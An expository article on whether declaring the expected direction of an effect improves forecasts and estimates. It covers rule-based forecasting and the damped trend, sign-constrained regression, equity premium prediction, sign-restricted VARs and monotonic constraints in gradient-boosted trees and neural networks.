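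The 2005 study covered 12 series, including car and airline accidents, airline revenues, personal computer sales and cigarette production. Armstrong and colleagues found that decomposition more than halved the error on the nine series that fully or partly met their conditions and had little effect on the other three. *Golden rule of forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015) puts the reduction on those nine at 64% and explains that the 56% in the original paper was a typographical error. The gain was 16% on one set of series and 64% on another, so it depends heavily on which series the researcher picks, and all of these results came from the same group.

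### Rules without declarations

The M3-Competition, a 3,003-series successor to the M-Competition, tested the rules without any declared directions. Adya, Collopy and colleagues (2000) knew almost nothing about what lay behind the series, so they treated every direction as unknown in their forecasts. *An Application of Rule-based Forecasting to a Situation Lacking Domain Knowledge* describes how they recalibrated some of the rules about causal forces and used a program to identify six features that people had previously judged by eye. This version of the system had 64 rules.

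Armstrong and colleagues report that this stripped-down version was still substantially more accurate than the random walk and the equal-weights combination on annual series. On quarterly, monthly and other short-period data, it did no better than equal weights. The annual result agrees with the 1993 experiment, since much of the system's advantage remained without the codes. It conflicts with the result on the 22 M-Competition series of unknown direction, where the rules had no advantage, but that sample is small.

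*Corrections to rule-based forecasting* reports that Adya's corrections brought no noticeable improvement on some of the original data, so the system does not seem to depend on the exact wording of its rules. In 1996 Vokurka, Flores and Pearce built an automatic system that identifies features of a series and picks a method. In Gardner's comparison, its six-year error on the 90 validation series was 17.0%, against 11.9% for the original rules, though Vokurka and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two systems.

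Later researchers have continued to match methods to features of the series. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Fildes and Petropoulos in which simple rules for selecting and weighting methods cut errors by 5%. In the M4 competition of 2018, the runner-up used machine learning to weight nine forecasting methods based on features calculated for each series, without declared directions.

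### The damped trend as a rival

In *Rule-based Forecasting vs. Damped-trend Exponential Smoothing*, Gardner argues for the damped trend using the same 126 series. He fitted it by average absolute error, rather than the squared error most researchers use, because the earlier studies had judged forecasts by absolute errors. He also adjusted outliers and, after looking at graphs, cut irrelevant early data from 16 series. The procedure involved some judgement but no declared directions. The table gives the MdAPE in per cent for the 90 validation series.

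| Round | One year, damped trend | One year, rules | Six years, damped trend | Six years, rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (18 series) | 1.6 | 2.5 | 16.9 | 13.0 |
| Second (36 series) | 2.7 | 3.1 | 16.1 | 9.1 |
| Third (36 series) | 3.3 | 3.2 | 12.8 | 14.2 |
| Average | 2.8 | 3.0 | 14.8 | 11.9 |

The one-year difference between 2.8% and 3.0% means little, because the damped trend's one-year error ranged from 2.6% to 3.4% when Gardner varied the fitting procedure on all 126 series. Its six-year error ranged only from 14.8% to 15.9%, so the rules' six-year lead is larger than the fitting choices could explain. Gardner could not test either difference for significance because the earlier papers did not report errors for individual series.

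He attributed part of the six-year gap to a few erratic series. One was General Motors, whose sales fell by 10% over the last six years of the fitting period, which ended with the 1970 strike. The damped trend projected a further decline, but sales grew by 250%. Removing General Motors and one other series lowers the damped trend's six-year error in the first round from 16.9% to 12.3%. Erratic series don't explain the gap in the second round, where removing six of them lowers the error only from 16.1% to 15.9%, still far above the rules' 9.1%.

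Knowledge other than direction also helped the General Motors forecast. Collopy and Armstrong wrote that the rule for an unusual final observation and their decision to project growth in percentage terms each had a substantial effect. The 11.9% therefore reflects both the expectation that sales would rise and the knowledge that last year's figure was a fluke.

Gardner concluded that it was hard to call the rules consistently more accurate, and that the damped trend was much simpler to run and understand. He accepted that the damped trend might be more accurate in the short term and the rules in the long term. He suggested adding the damped trend to the methods that the rules combine, and in 2001 Armstrong and colleagues agreed that this might be useful.

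### Direction or damping?

Rule-based forecasting also damps trends, so its gains over methods that don't damp them could come from damping alone. In 2015, Armstrong and colleagues averaged results from eight papers and found that damping cut errors by 12%.

The six-year figures suggest that most of the gain in accuracy came from damping and the other rules, and that declared directions added a smaller gain. On the 104 series with a known direction, the rules had an error of 14.3% with the direction codes off and 12.5% with them on. The damped trend had an error of 14.8% on all 126 series. The samples differ, so the comparison with the damped trend is rough, but without the codes the rules seem to have done little more than damp the trend.

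The contrary-series tests can't establish whether declared directions made the forecasts more accurate, because their baseline is Holt's method, which extrapolates every trend in full. Over six years, a damped trend with a factor of 0.8 projects only half the fall that Holt's method does, so the 43% gain would probably be much smaller against a damped-trend baseline.

Much of the sorting that the declarations do can be done from past data, without any judgement about causes. Armstrong and colleagues treated the causal direction as unknown for all 126 series and split them by whether the long-term and recent trends pointed the same way. Holt's method had 40% less error than the random walk in the 109 series where the trends agreed, and 8% less in the 17 where they did not. Sorting by the declared direction gave 48% less error for the series that agreed with it and 10% more for the contrary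 ones. The declarations therefore picked out the trends worth following somewhat better than the data alone.

None of these studies ran a direct test, which would forecast the same series twice with the damped trend, once unchanged and once with the trend set to zero wherever it conflicts with the declared direction.

### Who chose the codes, and when

Armstrong and Collopy coded the series themselves, mostly from short titles such as "Production of cement in Turkey", which they coded as growth. They did this years after the events, so knowing how things turned out might have influenced them. In their 2001 study they argued that this was unlikely, because they coded quickly and did not know what had happened to, for example, English aluminium production. They also asked five academics and three practitioners to code 18 series from their names, without any data. The most common answer matched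 their own code for 13 of the 18, and the mismatches were on series where the eight people were unsure or divided.

That is good evidence that other people reach the same codes, but hindsight may still have influenced them, since the eight also knew that most economies had grown over the twentieth century. This is more of a problem because growth codes covered 68% of the 126 series, while decay codes covered about 1% of the clear ones. There is therefore little evidence on whether people can spot a decline before it shows in the data.

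The authors' limited knowledge of the industries may also have weakened the results. They repeatedly describe their studies as a weak test, and expect that people who know an industry well would code it better than two forecasting researchers working from titles. That is plausible, but their studies did not test it.

### The 2015 exchange

*Golden rule of forecasting* turned these results into general advice to be conservative. Armstrong, Green and Graefe define this as staying consistent with everything known about the situation and about forecasting methods. They derived 28 guidelines from the rule and found 105 papers with relevant comparisons, 102 of which supported the guidelines.

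The guideline for contrary series is to ask at least three experts which direction they expect, adopt the majority view, and damp a conflicting trend heavily towards the latest value. The paper credits this guideline with a 31% reduction in error, based only on Armstrong and Collopy's own 1993 paper. The decomposition guideline is also based on a single paper, which Armstrong co-authored.

In *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, Gardner (2015) accepted the case for conservatism but not the reliance on judgement. He agreed with damping the trend of a variable or unstable series. He objected that the contrary-series guideline requires a forecaster to detect a change in causal forces as it happens, or to predict it, and to decide how long a series can run against its declared direction before the new trend becomes the norm. He advised forecasters to fit the damped trend before doing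 anything else and to use it as the benchmark for any subjective decision about causal forces.

Armstrong, Green and Graefe replied in *Golden Rule of forecasting rearticulated* (2015) that some commentators had disputed how widely the rule applies without challenging its logic or evidence. They added that a single violation of the rule is likely to raise forecast error by 44%. That figure averages over all the guidelines, most of which have nothing to do with causal direction, so it is weak evidence about contrary series.

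It also leaves Gardner's question about timing open. In the 1993 tests, each series kept one code throughout, except in the epidemics data. Tesla's deliveries fell in both 2024 and 2025, and the guideline does not specify how many years of decline should pass before a forecaster drops a growth code.

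## Does fixing the sign of an effect improve economic forecasts and estimates?

Fixing the sign of an effect can make estimates more accurate when data are scarce or noisy, but much of the gain comes from shrinkage, which can be done without declaring a direction. In the work below, researchers declare a direction for each input of an equation, rather than for a whole series as in rule-based forecasting. The simplest version uses only the signs.

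### Right signs and equal weights

A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Regression picks the weights that best fit past data. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes called models that get their weights any other way "improper" and argued that they can rival regression. His favourite version puts all the inputs on a common scale, gives each the sign an expert expects, and weights them equally.

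One of Dawes's tests used 111 psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty had rated some years after admission. He predicted the ratings from three items in each application: a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college. Regression weights fitted to half of the students gave predictions that had a correlation of 0.38 with the ratings of the other half. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.48. The admissions committee's judgements had a correlation of 0.19, although Dawes could make that comparison for only 23 students.

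Dawes and his colleague Corrigan also drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each problem, fixing only the signs. The table gives the average correlation between predictions and outcomes.

| Outcome | Human judges | Random weights, right signs | Equal weights | Regression on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| First-year grades | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
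| Faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Regression clearly beat equal weights only on the psychiatric diagnoses, with 861 patients and 11 test scores, or 78 patients per input. The study of first-year grades had 90 students and 10 inputs, or 9 students per input. Dawes estimated that fitted weights overtake equal ones at about 15 or 20 observations per input, which fits both results.

Equal weights do well because changing the weights often has little effect on the predictions. If X and Y are uncorrelated and on the same scale, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.80. A wrong sign does far more damage, as X + 2Y and 2X − Y have a correlation of zero.

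However, these comparisons don't isolate the value of the signs. Experts had also chosen the inputs, and Dawes considered this their main skill. Equal weighting removes the noise that comes from estimating weights, so part of its advantage over regression would remain wherever the signs came from. Correlation ignores the scale of the predictions. An equally weighted score can rank applicants, but a forecaster who wants next year's sales in units still has to estimate a scale.

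### Regression with the signs fixed

Sign-constrained least squares is a compromise between equal weights and ordinary regression. The analyst declares the signs and the data determine the sizes. With n observations of an outcome y and p inputs x, the method chooses the weights b that

minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − b₁xᵢ₁ − … − bₚxᵢₚ)², subject to bⱼ ≥ 0 for every input j

The analyst first multiplies by −1 any input that should lower the outcome, such as price in a demand equation. If ordinary regression already gives every weight the declared sign, the sign constraint changes nothing. Otherwise, it sets some weights to exactly zero, and the remaining weights adjust.

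Fixing the signs of effects helps most when inputs carry nearly the same information. Suppose a demand equation includes two nearly identical measures of market size, each with a true weight of 0.5. Ordinary regression might estimate weights of +10 and −9. These still sum to 1, but the equation relies on tiny differences between the two measures, which are mostly noise. If neither weight can be negative, both have to stay roughly between 0 and 1.

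Ordinary regression breaks down completely when there are more inputs than observations, because it can then fit any past data perfectly. Meinshausen (2012), in *Sign-constrained least squares estimation for high-dimensional regression*, proved that sign constraints alone can be enough in this situation. His main condition is that inputs with the same declared sign are, for the most part, positively correlated with each other. With high probability, the total error in the weights is then at most

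K × C × sσ/√n

where s is the number of inputs that really matter, σ is the size of the noise, and C depends on the correlations between the inputs. The number of inputs p enters only through K, which grows with the square root of its logarithm. At 95% confidence, going from 100 candidate inputs to 10,000 raises K from 3.8 to 4.9, so a hundredfold increase in inputs loosens the bound by only 27%.

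The usual alternative is the lasso, a regression that adds a penalty on the total size of the weights. The analyst has to choose how heavy the penalty is, often by trial on held-out data, while sign-constrained regression has no such setting. Slawski and Hein (2012), in *Non-negative least squares for high-dimensional linear models*, proved that for suitable inputs, the sign constraint itself acts like a penalty on the sum of the weights, and the prediction error is comparable to the lasso's. In Meinshausen's 1,000 simulations of locating faults in a network, adding a limit on the total size of the weights generally made the results worse.

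Both proofs hold only for certain inputs. If a data set contains both an input and its mirror image, such as the share of customers who stay and the share who leave, the constraint has no effect, because a negative weight on one can be replaced by a positive weight on the other. Slawski and Hein also show that the constraint does not prevent overfitting when the inputs are uncorrelated. Each weight is then the ordinary estimate if that is positive, and zero otherwise. With 100 observations of pure noise with a variance of 1, and 50 uncorrelated inputs that have no effect, ordinary regression produces predictions with an average squared error of 0.50. The sign constraint sets half of these weights to zero on average, which cuts the error to 0.25 but does not eliminate it.

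Meinshausen's proof also assumes that every declared sign is correct. It therefore gives no protection against a wrong declaration.

### Predicting stock returns

Stock returns are a hard test because almost all of their variation is noise. The quantity that researchers try to predict is the equity premium, the return on shares minus the return on a safe asset such as Treasury bills. The standard equation has one input, for example the ratio of dividends to share prices:

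next period's premium = intercept + slope × today's ratio

Goyal and Welch (2007), in *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, tested the variables that academics had proposed as predictors and found that they had mostly predicted poorly for thirty years. The historical average premium was usually a better forecast.

Campbell and Thompson (2008) replied in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* that no sensible investor would use these equations unmodified. In the early 1930s, for example, earnings were very high relative to share prices, which in theory predicts high returns. But the slope estimated from the data available at the time was negative, so the equation forecast a negative premium. Campbell and Thompson set the slope to zero whenever it had the wrong sign, which turned the forecast back into the historical average. They also tested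 replacing any negative forecast of the premium with zero.

They re-estimated each equation as new data arrived and forecast US returns through 2005, starting as early as 1927. Their measure, the out-of-sample R², is the percentage by which an equation's squared errors are smaller than those of the historical average. A negative value means the historical average was better. The table gives results for monthly returns, in per cent, for six of their twelve predictors.

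| Predictor | No restrictions | Slope sign fixed | Slope sign fixed and no negative forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividends relative to price | −0.65 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Ten-year earnings relative to price | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Return on equity | −0.93 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| Book value relative to market value | −0.43 | −0.43 | 0.00 |
| Treasury bill rate | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Consumption relative to wealth | −1.36 | −1.36 | 0.27 |

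Across the twelve predictors, fixing the slope's sign raised the R² for six, left five unchanged, and lowered one by 0.01 points. Only two of the gains were larger than 0.1 points. Both were for predictors that had done much worse than the historical average, and the rule raised their R² to about zero. The rule therefore helped mainly by preventing bad forecasts. For annual returns, it changed the result for only one predictor, return on equity, whose R² rose from −8.60% to −0.03%.

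Even the best monthly R² values are small, but Campbell and Thompson calculate that an R² of 0.43% could raise an investor's average monthly excess return over the safe rate by about a third, partly because the investor would take more risk. The predictor behind that figure, ten-year earnings relative to price, already had an R² of 0.33% without any restrictions.

Information about magnitude helped more than information about sign. For valuation ratios, a simple model of share prices implies an intercept of zero and a slope of one, so neither has to be estimated. With those values, the monthly R² ranged from 0.24% to 0.97% across eleven versions of the ratios, compared with −0.45% to 0.43% with sign restrictions alone. In annual data the fixed values sometimes did worse, lowering the R² for the plain dividend ratio from 5.53% to 2.20%.

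The test also involves some hindsight. Campbell and Thompson based the expected sign on theory and on an estimate from the full sample, which includes the years they were forecasting. An investor in 1930 did not have that estimate. The hindsight matters little for valuation ratios, where theory clearly predicts the sign, and more for variables such as inflation.

### How much of the gain is shrinkage?

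Setting a slope to zero can reduce error even when the declared sign is wrong. Suppose an analyst's estimates of a slope typically miss the true value by about 0.2 (the standard error), so their mean squared error is 0.2² = 0.040. The analyst then declares the slope positive and replaces every negative estimate with zero.

If the true slope is 0.1, the error falls to about 0.024. The declaration is right, so this is no surprise. If the true slope is −0.1, the declaration is wrong, yet the error still falls, to about 0.026. In that case 69% of the estimates are negative and become zero, which misses the truth by only 0.1, while a typical estimate misses by 0.2. The general formula, with a as the true slope divided by its standard error σ, is

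mean squared error = σ² × [N(a) − a × f(a) + a² × (1 − N(a))]

where N(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below a, and f(a) is the height of the normal curve at a. According to this formula, a wrong declaration still reduces the error as long as the true slope is less than about 0.17 on the wrong side of zero. If the true slope is −0.6, the error jumps to about 0.36, nine times the original.

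The last column of the table adds a method with no direction at all, which halves every estimate whatever its sign.

| True slope | Ordinary estimate | Negative estimates set to zero | Every estimate halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.100 |
| 0.1 | 0.040 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| −0.1 | 0.040 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| −0.6 | 0.040 | 0.360 | 0.100 |

When the true slope is small, halving the estimate beats the sign rule whether the declared direction is right or wrong. The sign rule is better when the true slope is large and the declared direction is correct, because it then barely changes the estimate. Declaring a direction therefore helps mainly by avoiding unnecessary shrinkage of large effects whose sign is declared correctly.

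A sign rule may therefore beat ordinary regression only because it shrinks the estimates. A fair test needs a control that shrinks them by the same amount but ignores direction. With a true slope of 0.1, the sign rule reduces the average size of the estimates by 22%. Multiplying every estimate by 0.78 does the same and gives an error of 0.025, compared with 0.024 for the sign rule. Another useful control is to declare the opposite sign. In this example, that would cut the error from ordinary regression's 0.040 to 0.026, so only about a sixth of the sign rule's gain depends on having the direction right.

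Campbell and Thompson's forecasts did not depend much on which valuation ratio they used, and they took this to illustrate the familiar principle that even false restrictions can help if they reduce variance more than they add bias. But they compared their sign rule with unrestricted regression and the historical average, not with a slope shrunk by the same amount. Gardner's comparison of rule-based forecasting with the damped trend raised the same difficulty for declared trends.

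### A partial control

Pettenuzzo, Timmermann and Valkanov (2008) come closest to that control in *Return Predictability under Equilibrium Constraints on the Equity Premium*. They used Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior belief about the slope, and centred the prior on zero. A weak version of the prior hardly moved the estimates, and a strong version pulled them most of the way to zero. They ran each version with and without constraints that fixed the sign of the slope and required the predicted premium to be non-negative at every date in the sample so far.

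They forecast monthly returns from 1950 to 2005 with 16 predictors. The figures below are their out-of-sample R² values, in per cent, averaged over all the predictors.

| Prior | No constraints | With constraints |
|---|---|---|
| Weak shrinkage | −0.24 | 0.16 |
| Strong shrinkage | 0.14 | 0.22 |

Strongly shrinking the slopes without constraining their signs raised the average by 0.38 points, almost as much as the 0.40 points from the sign constraints. Once the slopes were strongly shrunk, the constraints added only 0.08 points, as one would expect if they worked mainly by shrinking.

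But one predictor, the variance of stock returns, has a large influence on these averages because it forecast very badly under the weak prior, with or without constraints. When it is left out, the averages under the weak prior are −0.06% without constraints and 0.38% with them, and those under the strong prior are 0.18% and 0.28%. On the remaining 15 predictors, the constraints did better than strong shrinkage, so they seem to add some information beyond what shrinkage provides.

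Most of that information probably concerns the premium and not the slope. Pettenuzzo and colleagues found that their forecasts were very similar whether or not they fixed the slope's sign, as long as they required a non-negative premium. This requirement means that investors expect to earn at least as much on shares as on safe assets, so it also declares a direction, but for the outcome and not for the effect of an input.

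Their simulations help to explain why better estimates improve forecasts so little. They generated 5,000 artificial histories of 200 months each, in which the dividend yield had a true slope of 0.8 (in their units). Ordinary regression estimated the slope at 2.09 on average, with a standard deviation of 1.66. With both constraints, the average was 1.46 and the standard deviation 0.99. The typical forecast error, however, fell only from 4.303 to 4.300, because monthly returns are so noisy that even a perfect slope would not improve the forecasts much. The paper's text presents the fall in the slope's standard deviation as a fall in forecast error, but the accompanying table shows that the forecasts hardly changed.

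*Forecasting Stock Returns under Economic Constraints*, a later paper by the same economists (Pettenuzzo, Timmermann and Valkanov, 2013), drops the restriction on the slope's sign and keeps only the requirement that the forecast premium not be negative. Over 1947–2010 this constraint raised the average R² from −0.53% to 0.19% for monthly returns and from −5.27% to 3.10% for annual returns. The larger annual gain makes sense because the unconstrained annual equations had fewer independent observations. The constrained forecasts did better than the unconstrained ones in expansions, but the monthly ones did worse in recessions, when returns were often negative and the constrained forecasts could not be.

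In the same paper, averaging forecasts worked better than constraining them individually. An equal-weighted average of all the unconstrained monthly forecasts had an R² of 0.62%, while the constrained equations averaged 0.19%. Averaging is itself a form of shrinkage, because errors in individual slopes partly cancel. The constraint still helped when Pettenuzzo and colleagues first condensed the predictors into a few common factors, and that combination beat the plain average.

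### Predictors that stopped working

If a predictor is no longer related to returns, a sign rule can at best set its slope to zero, which returns the forecast to the historical average. *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) re-examined the 17 original variables and 29 newer ones with data to the end of 2021. More than a third of the newer variables no longer had a statistically significant relationship with returns, even in the data used to fit them. Half of the rest forecast poorly out of sample, and only a few variables still did reasonably well.

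Welch, Goyal and Zafirov's *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, an earlier version of this work, treats a slope that changes sign between the first and second halves of the sample as a warning. Some of these changes are noise around a small slope, and there a sign rule is useful. Others reflect a real change in the relationship, which the rule forces the forecaster to ignore. A regression on twenty years of data cannot easily tell these cases apart. Theory helps less than one might hope, because the sign of a predictive relationship can differ from the sign of the causal effect.

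### Several answers with the right signs

Economists also use signs to work out what caused what. A vector autoregression predicts each of several variables from the recent values of all of them, and each month's prediction errors mix the effects of several causes. If the interest rate rises unexpectedly, the central bank may have tightened its policy, or it may have reacted to unexpectedly strong growth. Separating these causes requires added assumptions, and assumptions about signs are among the least demanding.

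Uhlig (2005), in *What are the effects of monetary policy on output*, defined a monetary tightening as a policy change that does not lower the federal funds rate (the main US policy rate) and does not raise prices or the reserves that banks hold without borrowing from the central bank. He placed no restriction on the effect on output because he wanted to estimate it. Many possible tightenings satisfied these conditions, and together they showed no clear effect on real GDP.

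Arias, Caldara and Rubio-Ramírez (2015), in *The Systematic Component of Monetary Policy in SVARs*, also left output free but instead restricted how the central bank sets its interest rate, using signs and a few effects fixed at zero. Unlike the earlier study, they found that a tightening reduced output, as most economists believe. Both teams' assumptions look reasonable, so the conclusion can depend a lot on where the economist places the signs.

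A market with one price and one quantity shows why signs leave so much open. Let s be the percentage by which producers raise output when the price rises by 1%, and d the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases. Economic theory gives the signs, so both are positive. Call the surprise in quantity q and the surprise in price p. Then q + d × p is the part of the surprise due to shifts in demand, and q − s × p is the part due to shifts in supply. Suppose that the price and quantity surprises are equally large and uncorrelated, and that shifts in demand are unrelated to shifts in supply. The two parts must then have an average product of zero, which gives

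1 − s × d = 0, or s × d = 1

Supply might respond weakly to price and demand strongly (s = 0.1, d = 10), supply strongly and demand weakly (s = 10, d = 0.1), or both equally (s = 1, d = 1). All three combinations have the right signs and fit the data exactly. More data would reduce noise but would not help choose between them.

Kilian and Murphy made this point about the world oil market in *Why Agnostic Sign Restrictions Are Not Enough* (2012). Sign restrictions alone allowed models in which oil producers changed output implausibly fast in response to price. Kilian and Murphy argued that economists should also bound magnitudes, in particular how much oil supply can respond to price within a month, since new wells take far longer than that to drill. In the example above, limiting s to at most 0.1 means that d must be at least 10, which rules out most of the answers about demand that the signs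 alone allow.

Baumeister and Hamilton identified a less visible problem in *Sign Restrictions, Structural Vector Autoregressions, and Useful Prior Information* (2015). Researchers usually summarise the admissible answers by generating many at random, keeping those with the right signs, and reporting the middle of the range. The random procedure makes some answers more common than others, so it works as a hidden prior belief. In the price and quantity example, the standard procedure is equivalent to picking an angle evenly between 0° and 90° and setting s equal to its tangent. Half of the draws then have s below 1, and 41% have s between 0.5 and 2. This pattern comes entirely from the method of drawing, though a reader might take it as evidence that supply responds moderately to price. Baumeister and Hamilton showed that the hidden prior's influence doesn't disappear as the sample grows.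 They recommended that researchers state their beliefs about magnitudes openly and defend them.

Arias, Rubio-Ramírez and Waggoner defended the standard procedure with a proof in *Uniform Priors for Impulse Responses* (2025). They showed that it favours no particular values when a researcher considers all the responses of all the variables together, even if it favours certain values of any single response. That answers part of the criticism, but most readers of such studies care about one number, such as the effect of a tightening on output, and the hidden preference remains for that number. Kilian and Murphy's point also still stands, since an even spread over implausible answers is not much use.

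### Estimating a curve that slopes one way

Fixing the sign helps more when the data can in principle identify the answer, but only very imprecisely. For example, an economist might want to know how gasoline demand changes with price, without assuming a straight line. Price and demand affect each other, so the economist uses an instrument, a variable that moves the price but has no other effect on demand, such as the cost of transporting fuel. Estimating a whole curve this way is notoriously unstable, because small amounts of noise can produce large waves in the curve, including stretches where people seem to buy more as the price rises.

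Chetverikov and Wilhelm studied this problem in *Nonparametric Instrumental Variable Estimation Under Monotonicity* (2017). They required that the estimated curve never slope the wrong way, and assumed that higher values of the instrument go with higher prices. They proved that the two conditions together can make the estimates much more precise, because the constraint on the slope rules out the waves that noise tends to create.

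The gain is largest when the true curve is fairly flat or the sample is small. If the curve is steep and the sample is very large, the unconstrained estimate already slopes the right way almost everywhere, so the constraint has little to correct. In the simple slope calculation, with a standard error of 0.2, declaring a positive sign cut the error by 41% when the true slope was 0.1 and by almost nothing when it was 0.6.

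## How is a declared direction built into a machine-learning model?

Practitioners build in a declared direction as either a hard or a soft constraint. A hard constraint holds for every input, by construction or by proof, while a soft constraint only makes violations rarer. A hard constraint is simple in a linear regression, because each variable has one weight and the analyst fixes its sign. Decision trees and neural networks have no single number for each variable's effect, so they need other methods.

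### The formal definition

For a model f and an input x declared as increasing, the monotonicity constraint is:

f(x₁, …, x, …, xₙ) ≤ f(x₁, …, x′, …, xₙ) whenever x ≤ x′

XGBoost's *Monotonic Constraints*, part of the documentation for a widely used tree-building program, defines a constraint by how the model's output may change when one input rises and the others stay fixed. The output must rise or stay the same if the input is declared increasing, and fall or stay the same if it is declared decreasing.

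With several declared inputs, the output must not fall when any or all of them rise together and the undeclared inputs stay fixed. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, point out that it is enough to check the declared inputs one at a time, because any joint rise can be broken into single steps. But the check has to cover every starting point. Suppose a lender declares that both debt and missed payments raise risk, and a model predicts these risks:

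| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| High debt | 0.4 | 0.5 |

A model can follow the declared directions when each input changes alone but violate them when several change together. For example, it might lower a borrower's predicted risk from 0.5 to 0.4 if either high debt or missed payments were removed, but raise it to 0.6 if both were. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar case in a network trained on COMPAS, a data set about reoffending. Plots of each declared input around one person looked monotone, but the network gave a higher score to a case with lower values on those inputs.

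Holding other inputs fixed can describe a change that rarely happens. Suppose a model uses both income and the ratio of debt to income. Raising income at a fixed ratio compares someone who earns $40,000 and owes $12,000 with someone who earns $80,000 and owes $24,000. An ordinary pay rise leaves the debt unchanged and lowers the ratio. If the lender declares that risk falls with income and rises with the ratio, both effects of the pay rise lower the predicted risk.

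In the extreme case, one input is the exact opposite of another. Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021), in *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, warn that declaring both as increasing makes the problem ill posed. In the data, one input never changes while the other stays fixed, so the constraint applies only to combinations that never occur. As with mirror-image inputs in sign-constrained regression, the model's output can then rise or fall with either input on the real data.

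### Trees that reject wrong-way splits

A decision tree sorts cases into groups with yes-or-no questions, such as "is debt above 30% of income?", and predicts one value for each final group, or leaf. Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones. If every tree is monotone in the same direction, their sum is too.

The user gives each input a code of 1 for increasing, −1 for decreasing or 0 for no constraint. LightGBM, another program, uses the same codes. According to *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a comparison on credit data, both programs and a third, CatBoost, enforce the constraints while choosing splits, and only for numeric inputs, because categories have no natural order.

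The code in Debian's *split_evaluator.h*, a file from XGBoost 3.0.4, shows the procedure:

1. For each candidate split, the program calculates the best value for each of the two new groups. This is −G/(H + λ), where G and H are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the prediction error over the group, and λ shrinks the value towards zero. With squared error and λ = 0, it is the group's average remaining error.
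2. If a value lies outside the limits inherited from earlier splits, the program moves it to the nearest limit.
3. If the split is on a declared input and the two values run the wrong way, the program sets the gain from the split to minus infinity, so it never chooses that split.
4. After a split on an increasing input, the midpoint of the two values becomes a ceiling for the lower group and a floor for the upper group. After a split on an undeclared input, both groups keep the limits they had.

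The midpoint stops later splits from undoing the order. Two cases that differ only in the declared input follow the same path down the tree until a split on that input separates them. Below that split, every leaf on the lower side has a value at or below the midpoint, and every leaf on the upper side has a value at or above it.

In this invented example of 600 loans, the outcome is the share of each loan that the lender loses, and the declared direction is that more debt means larger losses. Each cell gives the average loss.

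| | 500 established customers | 100 new customers | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt below 30% of income | 0.22 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Debt above 30% of income | 0.56 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Each row contains half of each type of customer. The tree first splits on debt, which gives values of 0.30 for low debt and 0.60 for high debt. These rise with debt, as declared, so the program accepts the split and sets their midpoint, 0.45, as the ceiling for the low-debt group. It then considers splitting that group by type of customer. The best values are 0.22 and 0.70, but the ceiling lowers 0.70 to 0.45. This split therefore reduces the total squared error by 6.5 instead of 9.6, so the program may choose a different one.

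Suppose the program considers splitting the high-debt group again, at a debt of 45% of income, and the average losses are 0.70 below that point and 0.50 above it. The program rejects this split, even if losses really fall at high debt levels.

The ceiling of 0.45 is stricter than the declaration requires. Losses rise with debt for both types of customer, so the true averages satisfy the declaration, but the tree predicts 0.45 for a group whose average is 0.70. Later trees can make up some of the difference.

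Auguste, Smirnov and Malory (2020) proposed two looser methods in *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees*. Both use the opposite group's value as the limit instead of the midpoint, and update the limits elsewhere in the tree after each new split. In the example, if the program has already split the high-debt group into new customers at 0.80 and the rest at 0.56, the faster method keeps one ceiling per leaf, so it limits all low-debt customers to 0.56. The slower method keeps separate limits for different regions, so new customers with low debt only have to stay below the 0.80 for new customers with high debt, and the tree can predict the correct 0.70.

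Auguste and colleagues also found that splitting on a declared input near the top of a tree hurts the tree's fit, because it limits the values of every leaf below. They multiply the gain from such splits by a factor that grows with depth. With the penalty setting at 2, the factor is almost zero for the top two levels, 0.5 for the third and 0.75 for the fourth. On census data, their best combination of methods cut the prediction loss by up to 1% early in training and by about 0.1% at its lowest point, compared with LightGBM's method at the time.

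Other side effects depend on the software. XGBoost's documentation warns that its faster tree-building methods, which consider fewer split points, can produce trees that are too shallow because the constraints eliminate every candidate split, and it advises users to allow more split points. Since version 3.4.0, XGBoost has also supported constraints in trees that predict several outcomes at once. If a split would violate the constraint for one outcome, XGBoost gives both resulting groups the same value for that outcome and can still use the split for the others.

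In the documentation's example, the data come from a curve that rises overall but has real waves in it. The unconstrained model reproduces the waves, while the constrained model captures only the overall rise.

### Neural networks with restricted weights

A neural network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up with a constant, and passes the total through an activation function. A common choice is ReLU, which replaces negative totals with zero. If no weight is negative and the activation function never decreases, raising an input cannot lower the output.

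To handle declared decreases and undeclared inputs, designers treat the first layer differently. *Data-driven particle dynamics* (2025), a physics paper that uses such a network, gives the rule for each first-layer weight w:

- if the input is declared increasing, use |w|
- if the input is declared decreasing, use −|w|
- if the input is undeclared, use w

Later layers use |w| throughout. The training procedure can set w to any number, and the network still obeys the declaration.

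The drawback is that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can only form convex shapes, which curve upwards. Tan (2026) explains why in *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility*. ReLU is convex, a sum of convex functions with non-negative weights is convex, and applying a convex, non-decreasing function to that sum keeps it convex. Every layer's output is therefore convex, however large the network is.

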